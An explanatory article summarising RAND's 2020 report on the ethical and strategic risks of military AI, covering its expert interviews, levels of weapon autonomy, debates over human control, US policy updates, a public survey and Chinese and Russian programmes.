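# RAND's 2020 report on the ethical and strategic risks of military AI

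## How the report was made and the terms it uses

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, plan supplies, advise commanders and guide weapons. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence: Ethical Concerns in an Uncertain World*, by Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020), examines what such systems may do in war and the ethical, operational and strategic risks they bring. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation, published the report.

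Seven RAND researchers wrote the report: Forrest Morgan, Benjamin Boudreaux, Andrew Lohn, Mark Ashby, Christian Curriden, Kelly Klima and Derek Grossman. They wrote it for Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the US Air Force's federally funded research centre for studies and analyses. The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources commissioned it, which may help explain why it covers intelligence software as well as weapons. Besides the ethical risks, the sponsor worried that the United States might enter a future war at a disadvantage if it restrained itself and its rivals did not.

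The team did its research between October 2017 and September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018. It was not cleared for public release until March 2020, and the authors warn at the start that it no longer described the current state of the subject. Some passages are clearly dated. Before the spread of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, the authors wrote that human-level work with language was proving harder for computers than image recognition, and that machines could not yet find and patch software flaws as well as experienced people. The report is therefore best read as a record of informed opinion in 2018 and for its concepts, which depend less on the date.

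Five questions guided the work:

1. Which significant military uses of AI exist already or will emerge within 10–15 years, and with what benefits and risks?
2. What legal, moral or ethical problems do they raise, and how sensitive are US citizens to them?
3. Which uses are China and Russia pursuing, and do their leaders want norms or agreements that would constrain them?
4. Do ethical or cultural limits leave any of the three countries with weaknesses that an opponent could exploit?
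5. What should the Air Force do to gain the benefits while reducing the risks?

On exploitable weaknesses the authors came back almost empty-handed: they found no specific ones in any of the three countries.

### Evidence and interviews

The team began with the literature on AI and a preliminary legal assessment. It examined the expected capabilities under the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs fighting, and under just-war doctrine, the older tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight. For China and Russia, it read publications from both countries alongside English-language analysis. It also checked classified sources to avoid false statements about foreign programmes, but included nothing from them in the text. Finally, it surveyed the US public online. The authors report about 2,500 participants in the main text, but 2,047 responses, 1,586 of them usable,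 in an appendix.

Much of the discussion of benefits and risks is based on interviews with 29 experts. The team interviewed 24 of them using a structured protocol and the other five informally, and left the informal interviews out of its statistics. Of the 24, 17 had expertise in AI, five in China and four in Russia, with two people counted under both AI and China. Nine had worked in government, seven had served in the armed forces, and 23 were men. Those the authors thank by name include Paul Scharre, who wrote the book *Army of None* about autonomous weapons, and the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. The team chose the experts from publications, its own knowledge and the client's suggestions, so the group was well informed but not a random sample.

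Each interview lasted up to an hour. The interviewer began with open questions about what benefits and risks came to mind, and two researchers coded the answers independently. The interviewer then presented vignettes, short invented scenarios that changed one feature at a time. In one, a missile that hunts enemy radars circles over a military installation and waits for an operator to approve each target. In the next step, it loses contact with the pilots and attacks on its own. In the last, the target is a military facility close to homes and schools. The interviewer asked what ethical, operational or strategic risk each step posed.

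The benefit interviewees named most often was faster decisions (13 times), and the risk they named most often was decisions made too fast (seven times). When the interviewer asked specifically about ethics, 11 answers concerned machines making decisions that people should make, and nine concerned people trusting machines too much. Five interviewees named no specific ethical risk. The team asked five of the experts when AI would present a serious ethical dilemma. One thought it already did, three expected it to within five to ten years, and one thought it would take more than 15 years.

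Morgan and colleagues are less enthusiastic about speed than their interviewees were. Moving people, equipment and munitions often takes far longer than deciding, so a quicker decision may gain little. In a standoff, a slower pace can give an adversary time to back down or offer talks. A military that picks its weapons for speed may also end up with weaker safeguards. The other benefits interviewees hoped for had fewer drawbacks. They hoped software could sift more data than any team of analysts, find objects in imagery, warn planners of blunders, or work where enemy defences make it too dangerous to send crews.

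The researchers also used Cronbach's alpha to test whether experts who gave one answer in a set tended to give the others too. The statistic comes close to 1 when they do. For *k* possible answers it equals *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *S*/*T*), where *S* is the sum of the variances of the individual answers and *T* is the variance of the total score. Alpha was 0.75 for the benefits and only 0.13 for the risks. The researchers infer that the experts thought of the benefits more or less interchangeably, while their fears fell into separate groups. A further analysis found three main groups: dangerous errors and vulnerabilities (20 percent of the variance), a greater likelihood of war (14 percent) and overconfidence in the machine's results (12 percent).

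With 24 interviewees, these figures are suggestive at best. Not everyone was asked every question because time ran short. Interviewees also chose their own definition of AI and their own time frame, anywhere from the present to 30 years ahead, so RAND's researchers ran no regressions. A count of 13 shows how often a point came up, but it is a poor guide to how many experts would have agreed with it.

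### AI, autonomy and the commander's decision

Every interviewee defined AI somewhat differently. The authors settle for a definition from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon: "the capability of computer systems to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Because of the word "normally", what counts as AI changes over time. Software loses the label once machines routinely do its task, as happened with chess computers and tax programs. The authors accept the definition for general discussion and otherwise prefer to name the particular application, technique or level of autonomy.

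Some AI techniques are easier for people to understand than others. Older systems follow scripted rules. Machine-learning systems improve by finding patterns in large amounts of data, and deep learning, a more sophisticated form of machine learning, does this with many-layered artificial neural networks. Deep learning drove the advances in image recognition that the report considers, but an operator cannot easily trace why a deep network gave a particular answer.

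RAND's researchers base their account of autonomy on delegation. Anyone who delegates a task to a person or machine gives up some control over how it gets done. A machine that follows a complete script is merely automated, one that operates without rules or boundaries is fully autonomous, and nearly all real systems fall somewhere in between.

The report then distinguishes autonomy in motion, which is found in machines that act in the physical world, such as drones and robotic vehicles, from autonomy at rest, which is found in software, such as programs for intelligence analysis or decision support. Public alarm has centred on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the diplomatic term for weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and software can look harmless by comparison.

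Morgan and colleagues think this impression may be mistaken, and they illustrate why with a hypothetical strike on the wrong target. A senior commander wants human judgment behind any decision to attack and believes it is there, since the recommendation has come up through the chain of command. The commander does not know that software lower down processed the intelligence on which the recommendation rests. People order and carry out the strike, but an algorithm does much to determine who dies. Morgan and colleagues call this "humans-in-motion". The case shows how software could shape a killing without an autonomous weapon being involved, a possibility that rules covering only weapons would miss.

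### Three levels of human involvement

To describe where people stand in relation to a weapon, the authors use the observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, which the Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1980s. Observing and orienting mean detecting and identifying a target. Deciding and acting mean engaging it and possibly destroying it. A force that completes the loop faster than its enemy can strike before the enemy attacks or escapes. The moral weight falls on the decision to engage, and the levels differ in what a person does at that moment:

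- **Semiautonomous (human in the loop).** The weapon may find and track targets, but a person must authorise each attack.
- **Supervised autonomous (human on the loop).** The weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Fully autonomous (human out of the loop).** The weapon selects and attacks targets, and no person is able to intervene.

These levels depend on how much a person can intervene, not on how sophisticated the software is. A loitering missile running a simple script counts as fully autonomous if nobody can call it back.

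The engineering difference between the levels may be very small. Aegis, a missile defence system on US Navy ships that dates from 1983, has settings in which an operator must authorise engagements and another in which the operator only supervises. Pushing a button switches between them. Even without a change of setting, a supervised weapon is fully autonomous in practice if the loop runs too fast for a person to react. The authors add that an easy conversion may still be unsafe, because designers need to plan the controls from the start.

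Outsiders may be unable to tell what level of autonomy an adversary has chosen for a weapon, because that choice may leave hardly any physical evidence. The report draws a comparison with chemical weapons, where governments dispute the proof even though inspectors have physical evidence to examine.

RAND acknowledges that the concept of the loop has limits. It suits weapons that engage targets better than it suits logistics or decision support. How much the loop covers is also open to interpretation. Someone who approves the launch of a missile that then loiters and strikes several times might still count as "in the loop". So would the commander in the strike example, who authorises the attack in person but knows little about where the target came from.

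### The classes of risk

Morgan and colleagues sort the dangers of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks. They compiled the list from published work and the interviews. They present it as an overview and don't claim it is exhaustive.

| Class | Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Law of armed conflict | A weapon fails to tell civilians from combatants, or cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain |
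| Ethical | Accountability and moral responsibility | Nobody can properly answer for an attack that a machine chose |
| Ethical | Human dignity | A machine with no understanding of death takes a human life |
| Ethical | Human rights and privacy | Governments use AI to watch, censor or deceive people |
| Operational | Trust and reliability | Operators reject a system they do not understand, or obey it when it is wrong |
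| Operational | Hacking, data poisoning and adversarial attacks | An enemy breaks into a system, corrupts its training data or feeds it inputs that fool it |
| Operational | Accidents and emergent risks | Complex systems interact at high speed in ways nobody predicted |
| Strategic | Thresholds | Leaders resort to force more readily when fewer of their own troops are in danger |
| Strategic | Escalation management | Fighting at machine speed spreads before diplomats can contain it |
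| Strategic | Proliferation | Cheap and openly available technology reaches terrorists and other malicious actors |
| Strategic | Strategic stability | AI locates an enemy's nuclear launchers and so weakens deterrence |

The boundaries between the ethical, operational and strategic classes of risk are loose. The report says that whether an unreliable weapon is a moral or a practical problem depends on the ethical theory one starts from. The classes also draw on different sources. Interviewees most readily raised errors, overconfidence and war, which are mainly operational and strategic risks. The ethical class relies more on campaigners, above all Human Rights Watch, whose reports are cited for most of the case against autonomous weapons. The classification also matters for diplomacy, because the authors doubt that China and Russia share American ethical concerns but expect any government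 to fear weapons that malfunction or start a war by accident.

### The exclusion of general AI

The table omits one much-discussed danger, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human beings across any intellectual task. The authors looked only 10–15 years ahead and thought a superintelligence like Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films, was unlikely to appear in that time, so they set aside the risk to human existence. Counted from 2018, that period ends between 2028 and 2033, so as of late 2026 it is too early to judge the forecast.

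Leaving out artificial general intelligence is harder to defend now, because the Pentagon has a legal duty to plan for it. In December 2025 the U.S. Congress ordered a steering committee on AI systems that may "approach or achieve" general intelligence, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act. The vice chief of staff of the Air Force has a seat on the committee, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon also renamed its chief AI office in November 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the mission stayed the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

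RAND researchers now run exercises in which participants face a national security crisis during the development of general AI, as Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. In March 2025, Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre 2025). Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace without threatening human survival. Morgan and colleagues had treated general AI as a question of human survival, and by setting that question aside they also overlooked more ordinary military risks like this one.

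## Human control over the use of force

Human Rights Watch and other campaigners argue that fully autonomous weapons cannot obey the law of armed conflict, leave nobody accountable for unlawful deaths and violate human dignity. Morgan and colleagues present replies to these arguments but expressly decline to settle the disputes over law and dignity. They also give no verdict on accountability.

### The case against autonomous weapons

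Under the law of armed conflict, a force must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military objective, and must take precautions to spare civilians. Critics doubt that a machine can meet these requirements. In a city where fighters wear no uniforms, a soldier may have to read a stranger's body language to tell a frightened civilian from an attacker. Proportionality requires weighing lives against a military objective case by case, which critics regard as an ethical judgment rather than a calculation. If they are right, existing law already forbids weapons that leave these decisions to a machine.

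Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, so legality should depend on how they use it. An autonomous weapon that hunts warships on the open ocean, or strikes an isolated military site, may never require a hard judgment about civilians. Better technology may also allow such weapons to operate lawfully in more places. These points refute the claim that autonomous weapons are illegal everywhere, but they do little to weaken the objection to using them in cities.

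The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* places the legal duties on people, not weapons, and finds no rule against autonomy as such. Some critics agree that the duties fall on people, but argue that if a person must judge whether an attack is lawful, nobody may use a weapon that attacks without such a judgment. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one judgment at launch can cover every attack that follows.

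The argument about accountability starts from its purposes, which are to deter wrongdoing, make somebody responsible for obeying the law, and identify who should be punished or make amends. Punishing a machine serves none of these purposes. It is also hard to hold a person accountable, because the operator did not choose the target, and the programmers and testers did not help decide to use the weapon. Under the law of armed conflict, victims cannot bring the negligence claims that they could bring under domestic law.

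Defenders answer that someone in the chain of command can already be held responsible. According to the *Law of War Manual*, people who use an autonomous weapon must refrain if they expect excessive civilian harm, and may have to take more precautions when the weapon is more autonomous. Critics respond that it is unclear who "uses" such a weapon. The manual's rule works well enough for a reckless launch, but it is much less help in assigning blame when a commander takes reasonable care and the software then does something nobody foresaw.

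The dignity argument concerns how people are killed, regardless of who they are. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone. Some in the armed forces have similar doubts. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that it was not reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life.

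The reply in the report is that fear and anger lead soldiers to make terrible mistakes, and that machines feel neither. Human Rights Watch counters that soldiers also feel compassion, which holds them back. Neither point fully answers Heyns's objection, which would apply even to a machine that never hit a civilian. Better engineering therefore cannot answer it, though it might eventually answer the legal argument.

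### Limits of the human in the loop

Keeping a human in the loop seems to address all three concerns, because a person can check that an attack is lawful, answer for it afterwards and bring human feeling to the decision. Morgan and colleagues add that people and computers usually make different kinds of mistake, so a person may catch an error the machine missed. If the machine picks a wrong target with probability *p* and the operator catches the mistake with probability *c*, the chance of a wrongful attack is *p*(1 − *c*). The safeguard prevents few wrongful attacks when *c* is close to zero, which can happen for several reasons.

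Operators may no longer need to approve attacks. A button switches a ship's Aegis combat system from "Semi-Auto" or "Auto SM", which require an operator's approval, to "Auto-Special", which requires only supervision. Auto-Special is meant for attacks too large for the crew to manage, when a supervisor also has the least time to think. Some newer weapons can run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

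Supervision can also fail without any change of setting if the engagement moves too fast for a person to keep up or the enemy jams the radio link.

A single approval may also cover later strikes whose risks the operator cannot assess. For example, an operator might authorise the launch of a weapon that circles for hours and strikes several times, but can weigh the risk to civilians only at launch. If a family takes shelter beside the third target two hours later, nobody has considered the risk to them, even though there was arguably a human in the loop.

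Two accidents with Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships at close range, show how such a system can mistake its target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the crew of the battleship USS *Missouri* thought an Iraqi missile was approaching and fired chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. A Phalanx on the nearby USS *Jarrett*, in an automatic mode, detected the chaff and shot at it. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt. In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for Japanese forces to shoot down. A Phalanx locked onto the aircraft instead and destroyed it. The crew ejected safely.

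During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew. In another Patriot incident, a US Navy aircraft was mistaken for an Iraqi missile, and its pilot died. Operators were supervising the system but trusted it too much. Morgan and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for contrary evidence. They cite an Army Research Laboratory study that attributed such incidents partly to operators "trusting the system without question".

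Four accidents cannot show how often operators fail, and the report also describes an operator who succeeded. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to pass on a computer warning of five American missiles, which turned out to be false. People also make fatal errors of their own. In 1988 an operator aboard the USS *Vincennes* fired the Aegis missiles that brought down an Iranian airliner. Having a person involved therefore guarantees little unless that person has the time, information and confidence to disagree with the machine. Deep learning makes disagreeing harder, because an operator who cannot trace how the software reached an answer has little basis for questioning it.

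### Control, judgment and design limits

Many campaigners and scholars want the law to require meaningful human control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, two of the scholars who developed the idea, argue that people must exercise control before a war, when they design and train a system, and during it, when they attack with the system. They also argue that there must be a way to hold people accountable afterwards.

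The United States objects to meaningful human control as a standard. At UN talks in 2016, its delegation called it "subjective and thus difficult to understand". In 2018 the delegation added that the phrase could obscure the real difficulties of how people and machines work together. The United States prefers appropriate human judgment, the standard in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In its view, the purpose is to make weapons do what commanders intend, and more autonomy may sometimes achieve that better.

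Morgan and colleagues take no position on that claim, but they find the American standard "somewhat nebulous" too, because "appropriate" needs a definition. Vagueness is therefore little reason to prefer one phrase over the other.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" has practical consequences. A commander might study a stretch of sea, find only enemy warships there, and launch a missile that will choose among them and cannot be recalled. The commander has plainly exercised judgment, but it is much more doubtful that they have kept control of the missile. A standard based on judgment therefore leaves more room for fully autonomous weapons, provided that somebody thinks carefully before launch.

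In 2018 the United Kingdom proposed a life-cycle approach, in which human control extends from national policy through design, testing, rules of engagement and targeting to the assessment of damage after a strike. This includes decisions made outside the loop, such as whether to test a system in realistic conditions. It also divides responsibility among developers, commanders and operators, which could make it easier for each to blame the others. The approach works only if someone has a defined duty at each stage.

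The report also lists limits that designers could build into weapons:

- A weapon should operate only for a set time. Directive 3000.09, in the version the authors used, required it to finish within the period the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
- It should stay inside a set area. If it strays, it might end the mission and return to base.
- It should perform only certain tasks, with stricter controls and more testing if it can target people as well as objects.
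- An operator should be able to redirect or stop it. The need is most urgent in lethal offensive operations near civilians.

The RAND report also says that operators should be able to find out why a system acted as it did, and that forces should keep checking a system's reliability after it enters service.

Unlike human intervention, limits on an autonomous weapon's time, area and task still work when the enemy jams its communications link. The RAND report nevertheless calls for failsafe overrides on every autonomous weapon, including those that will sometimes run with full autonomy, which it defines as operation in which nobody can intervene. An override can return such a weapon to human supervision while the link works, but after that its safety depends on the limits set before launch.

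### Directive 3000.09 since 2018

RAND worked from the 2012 directive as amended in 2017. The Department of Defense replaced it with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 25 January 2023. The new version keeps the standard of appropriate human judgment and applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed vehicles and aircraft with people at the controls.

Breaking Defense reported that the revised directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for approval decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) states that commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, so a fully autonomous weapon can comply with American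 policy.

A larger change may be under way. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. One stated aim of the order was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

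The update was due on 3 September. It was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished it on time. Meanwhile, a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An internal memo has also set near-term deadlines for the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

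Gallego's concern about testing matters because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Pentagon could keep the phrase and still weaken the safeguard, for example by giving operators less evidence about how a weapon behaves. The CSIS analysis addresses a different gap by proposing to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The rules could then cover the intelligence software in RAND's example of a mistaken strike, which they would miss if they applied only to individual weapons.

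### The survey of the American public

Public opinion may have some bearing on whether autonomous weapons are lawful. The Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Some critics argue that public opposition makes autonomous weapons unlawful under this clause, although lawyers interpret the clause in different ways.

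The RAND team surveyed Americans using statements adapted from the scenarios in its expert interviews, each shortened to a single sentence. It tested the questionnaire on about 30 colleagues, then recruited respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent received $0.71 for answering 26 questions, plus nine about themselves, and rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team discarded the fastest and slowest tenth of responses, along with others that looked careless, which left 1,586 usable responses.

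| Would it be ethical for the US military to use... | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation | 17 | almost 70 | 2.20 |
| The same missiles close to civilians | 15 | 72 | 2.13 |
| Such missiles only with human authorisation | about 70 | about 17 | 3.82 |
| A swarm of autonomous drones against enemy combatants | 45 | 33 | 3.15 |
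| Autonomous weapons when an enemy without them is winning | 40 | 36 | 3.05 |
| Autonomous weapons when an enemy with them is winning | 67 | 13 | 3.82 |
| A program that locates enemy targets | 87 | 6 | 4.26 |
| A program that advises commanders how to attack | 58 | 11 | 3.93 |

Respondents accepted using armed drones against other machines more readily than against people. Protecting soldiers from an attacking drone swarm scored 4.13, and destroying an enemy swarm pre-emptively scored 3.89. Other answers also depended on whether a machine would kill. A fighter jet that takes over from a distracted pilot and flies home scored 4.06, but one that takes over and destroys the remaining targets scored 2.75. The least acceptable idea was making fake videos of foreign leaders, which 76 percent objected to even though it involves no weapon.

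Fifty-seven percent of respondents thought autonomous weapons were ethically prohibited because nobody could hold them accountable, and 46 percent because they violated human dignity. Fifty-three percent wanted the United States to work with other countries towards a ban, and 22 percent did not. Yet 63 percent expected autonomous weapons to be more accurate than people, and the same share supported continued investment in military AI. These views are compatible, because military AI includes much besides autonomous weapons.

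The clearest result comes from two questions about a losing battle that differ only in whether the enemy has autonomous weapons. Support rose from 40 to 67 percent when the enemy had them. The 67 percent is not directly comparable with the 17 percent who accepted missiles without human authorisation, because the battle questions do not specify whether a person approves each strike, and some respondents may have imagined weapons attacking other weapons.

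Some of the other figures should be read with caution. Respondents could have rejected the statement accepting missiles "only" with authorisation either because they opposed the missiles or because they thought authorisation unnecessary. The 58 percent for programs that advise commanders may be a misprint, because an average of 3.93 would require roughly four-fifths of those who agreed to have agreed strongly. Morgan and colleagues also write that respondents with military experience felt more strongly that autonomous weapons should be banned, but the table in their appendix shows no statistically significant difference.

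The survey sample was not representative of the country. Fifty-three percent had a four-year degree, against 30 percent nationally, and only 6 percent were Hispanic, against 18 percent. Democrats made up 44 percent of respondents and 31 percent of the population. The political imbalance probably mattered little, because weighting each party group by its share of the population would have lowered the average score for a ban only from 3.52 to 3.48. Self-selection is a more serious problem, because people who do paid tasks online may differ from others in ways that this kind of weighting cannot correct. The report's two-point margin of error for some answers does not account for those differences.

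Earlier surveys lend some support to RAND's findings. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Fifty-five percent opposed completely autonomous weapons, and 53 percent supported a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill. In 2016 Michael Horowitz surveyed 1,043 people through Mechanical Turk, as RAND did, and found more support for developing the weapons among those who feared that others would do so. RAND therefore has reasonably good evidence that Americans' views depended on human authorisation and on what the enemy was doing. Its evidence is weaker on exactly how many people held each view, and it cannot show what Americans think in 2026. It also gives only limited support to the public-conscience argument against these weapons, since many people who disliked them in principle would apparently have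 accepted them against an enemy that used them first.

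## Military AI in the United States, China and Russia

China and Russia largely determine whether American forces would ever face an enemy that used autonomous weapons first. In 2018 Morgan and colleagues found that both countries, like the United States, were vigorously developing military AI, but they identified no country that relied on fully autonomous weapons to attack. They wrote in their summary that China and Russia "do not appear to have the same ethical concerns as the United States", but their country chapters support the weaker claim that the Chinese and Russian governments faced less public scrutiny and fewer legal checks.

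### What each country was building

The United States had long let machines shoot down incoming missiles but was much more cautious about machines that search for targets. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile could loiter, search for ships and attack the ones it found. The Navy briefly configured it to do this in the early 1990s but never used it that way, and withdrew it for fear of hitting the wrong ship. The X-47B, an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, landed on an aircraft carrier by itself in 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015, before the Navy cancelled it.

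RAND's researchers attribute this restraint partly to the difference between attack and defence. An attacker chooses the time and place, so a machine's speed is less useful than it would be to a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles. An attacker can also hold off if civilians are in danger, which a defender may not be able to do. Past accidents had also made officers wary.

However, ethics was only part of the reason. The Navy gave up the X-47B because it cost too much and was not stealthy enough. Meanwhile, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile was in development, and its maker, Lockheed Martin, advertised that it could select and attack targets without satellite navigation or a communications link. Morgan and colleagues thought the missile might have to be fully autonomous.

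Most new American investment went into software, such as Project Maven, which sorts surveillance footage. The military had long invested in such software. During the Gulf War of 1990–1991, a program called DART helped plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. The head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded that DART had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. Planning software can also be risky, though. An experiment called SAPE, tested in 1991, was meant to cut the time needed to rewrite the American nuclear war plan from 18 months to three days, and the time needed to retarget missiles from eight hours to three minutes. The experiment ended when the Soviet Union collapsed.

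China was working on a wider range of robotic weapons, including stealth attack drones, armed ground vehicles and a 30-metre uncrewed warship. Its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), was especially interested in swarms of drones that coordinate with one another. In December 2017 a display in Guangzhou flew 1,180 small drones in formation, then a world record. The PLA apparently planned to have aircraft launch and recover swarms that would watch, jam and strike a target such as an aircraft carrier. The evidence cited is a mural that a RAND researcher photographed in a Beijing military museum, so it shows an ambition rather than a capability.

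The evidence on target recognition is better. The PLA issued procurement notices for deep-learning software that could distinguish warships from civilian vessels in photographs, infrared images and radar data. One Chinese air defence system could track 32 targets but displayed only eight, which suggests that its designers expected it to handle more than an operator could control.

Chinese military writers also wanted AI to advise commanders. An article that the defence ministry featured called AI an "indispensable digital staff officer" that would help time an operation and identify the enemy's main effort. Other writers doubted that a machine could master the art of command.

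The Communist Party had its own reasons to be cautious about military AI. The PLA answers to the Party, which keeps its officers under constant political supervision, and software might produce answers the Party dislikes. In 2017 the authorities shut down two Chinese chatbots after they expressed no love for the Party. But reluctance to delegate could also favour machines, because generals may trust a centrally controlled weapon more than a junior officer. Morgan and colleagues expected the PLA to accept a good deal of autonomy, but only within limits and under close supervision.

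Russia's "combat robots" were mostly remote-controlled. The best known was the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank with a 30-mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, which reportedly performed poorly in Syria. Russian officials wanted 30 percent of the country's military equipment to be robotic by 2025, but in 2018 Russia still had no armed drone comparable to the American Predator, which had entered combat 17 years earlier.

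Russia had gone further in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radios and radars. Its Bylina system analyses the battle, picks targets, decides how to disable them and sends orders to jamming units. Russia planned to start buying the system in 2018 and to equip every electronic-warfare brigade with it by 2025. Officers monitor Bylina, so it looks more like supervised autonomy under the report's definitions, although RAND's researchers call it fully autonomous.

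Experts interviewed for the report also expected Russia to use AI for disinformation, by replacing paid writers with networks of automated accounts and by faking videos of real people. Some of this needs little money. One interviewee said "a couple of guys in their basement" could doctor videos or train an army of bots.

### Money and people

| Country | What helped | What hindered |
|---|---|---|
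| United States | Leading private companies; long experience with autonomy; thorough weapons testing | Sceptical commanders; technology workers who oppose military contracts |
| China | State funding; local governments and firms that follow central priorities; access to citizens' data | Corruption; a fragmented military bureaucracy; too few specialists |
| Russia | Steady funding; a state-controlled arms industry that can change direction quickly | A small budget; little competition between firms; emigration |

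The Russian government spent about $36 million a year on AI research projects between 2007 and 2017, compared with roughly $200 million a year in the United States. The Russian figure probably leaves out a lot of spending, because much of the defence research budget is secret. Russia also ranked 33rd in the world for the number of AI publications. Emigration was a further weakness, with about 100,000 Russians moving to developed countries each year, some 40 percent of them with a higher education, and half of doctoral students hoping to leave.

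The Chinese figures are much less reliable. Morgan and colleagues quote Lieutenant General VeraLynn Jamison, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, who said that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend $70 billion by 2020. They compare these figures with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent on all emerging technologies in 2017. Even if both countries' figures are right, the comparison is weak because China's apparently cover the whole country, while the American figure covers only one department.

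Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, reached a much lower estimate. Working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, they started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018. They used project descriptions to estimate how much of each kind of research concerned AI:

- **Basic research:** 1–3 percent of 64.9 billion yuan.
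- **Applied research and development:** 3–10 percent of 371.8 billion yuan.
- **Military research:** at most 10 percent of about 185 billion yuan. The ministry did not itemise 308.8 billion yuan of its science spending, and they presumed that at least some of this was military. The 185 billion is an upper limit. It counts all of the unitemised money as military, which they considered highly unlikely, and assumes that about 60 percent of it paid for research and development.

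The first two items come to between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion, and the third to no more than $2.7 billion. The upper limits add up to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold warn that the component estimates are rough and only establish the order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence in their overall estimate of a few billion dollars, but more confidence that China was not spending tens of billions a year.

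Jamison may have been counting other things, such as equipment purchases or private investment, so the CSET estimate does not directly refute the $12 billion figure. But it does make $70 billion a poor guide to state-funded research. Some inflated figures may come from announced budgets. *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) found it unclear how much of their promised AI funding Chinese governments were actually spending.

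China's national total was lower, but its military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more, according to a South China Morning Post report on a later CSET study of more than 18,300 PLA contracts.

### China's definition of an autonomous weapon

Of the three governments, only China called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS). The United States and Russia argued that existing law was enough. In a working paper for the UN talks, Russia (2018) praised the forum for balancing humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests". Russia accepted that people should keep a "due level of human control" but wanted each state to decide what that meant. It suggested that algorithms could provide the control because people write them, a standard that almost any weapon could meet.

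China's position sounded stricter, but it depended on a list of five characteristics that China presented in April 2018. If a weapon must have all five to count as a LAWS, the ban would cover almost nothing. Morgan and colleagues rule out the Aegis missile defence system because its operators can stop it. They rule out a loitering munition, a missile that circles until it finds a target, unless it learns and changes its behaviour unpredictably. The full list gives the same result:

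| China's criterion | Aegis, firing automatically under supervision | Loitering munition that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough payload to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: no person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, an operator supervises | Arguably, after launch |
| No termination: nobody can stop it once it starts | No, an operator can stop it | Yes |
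| Indiscriminate effect: it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it engages incoming threats | No, if it attacks only one kind of target, such as radars |
| Evolution: it learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No, if its software stays fixed |

The fourth criterion makes the ban nearly redundant because the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The fifth criterion describes a weapon that few commanders would want.

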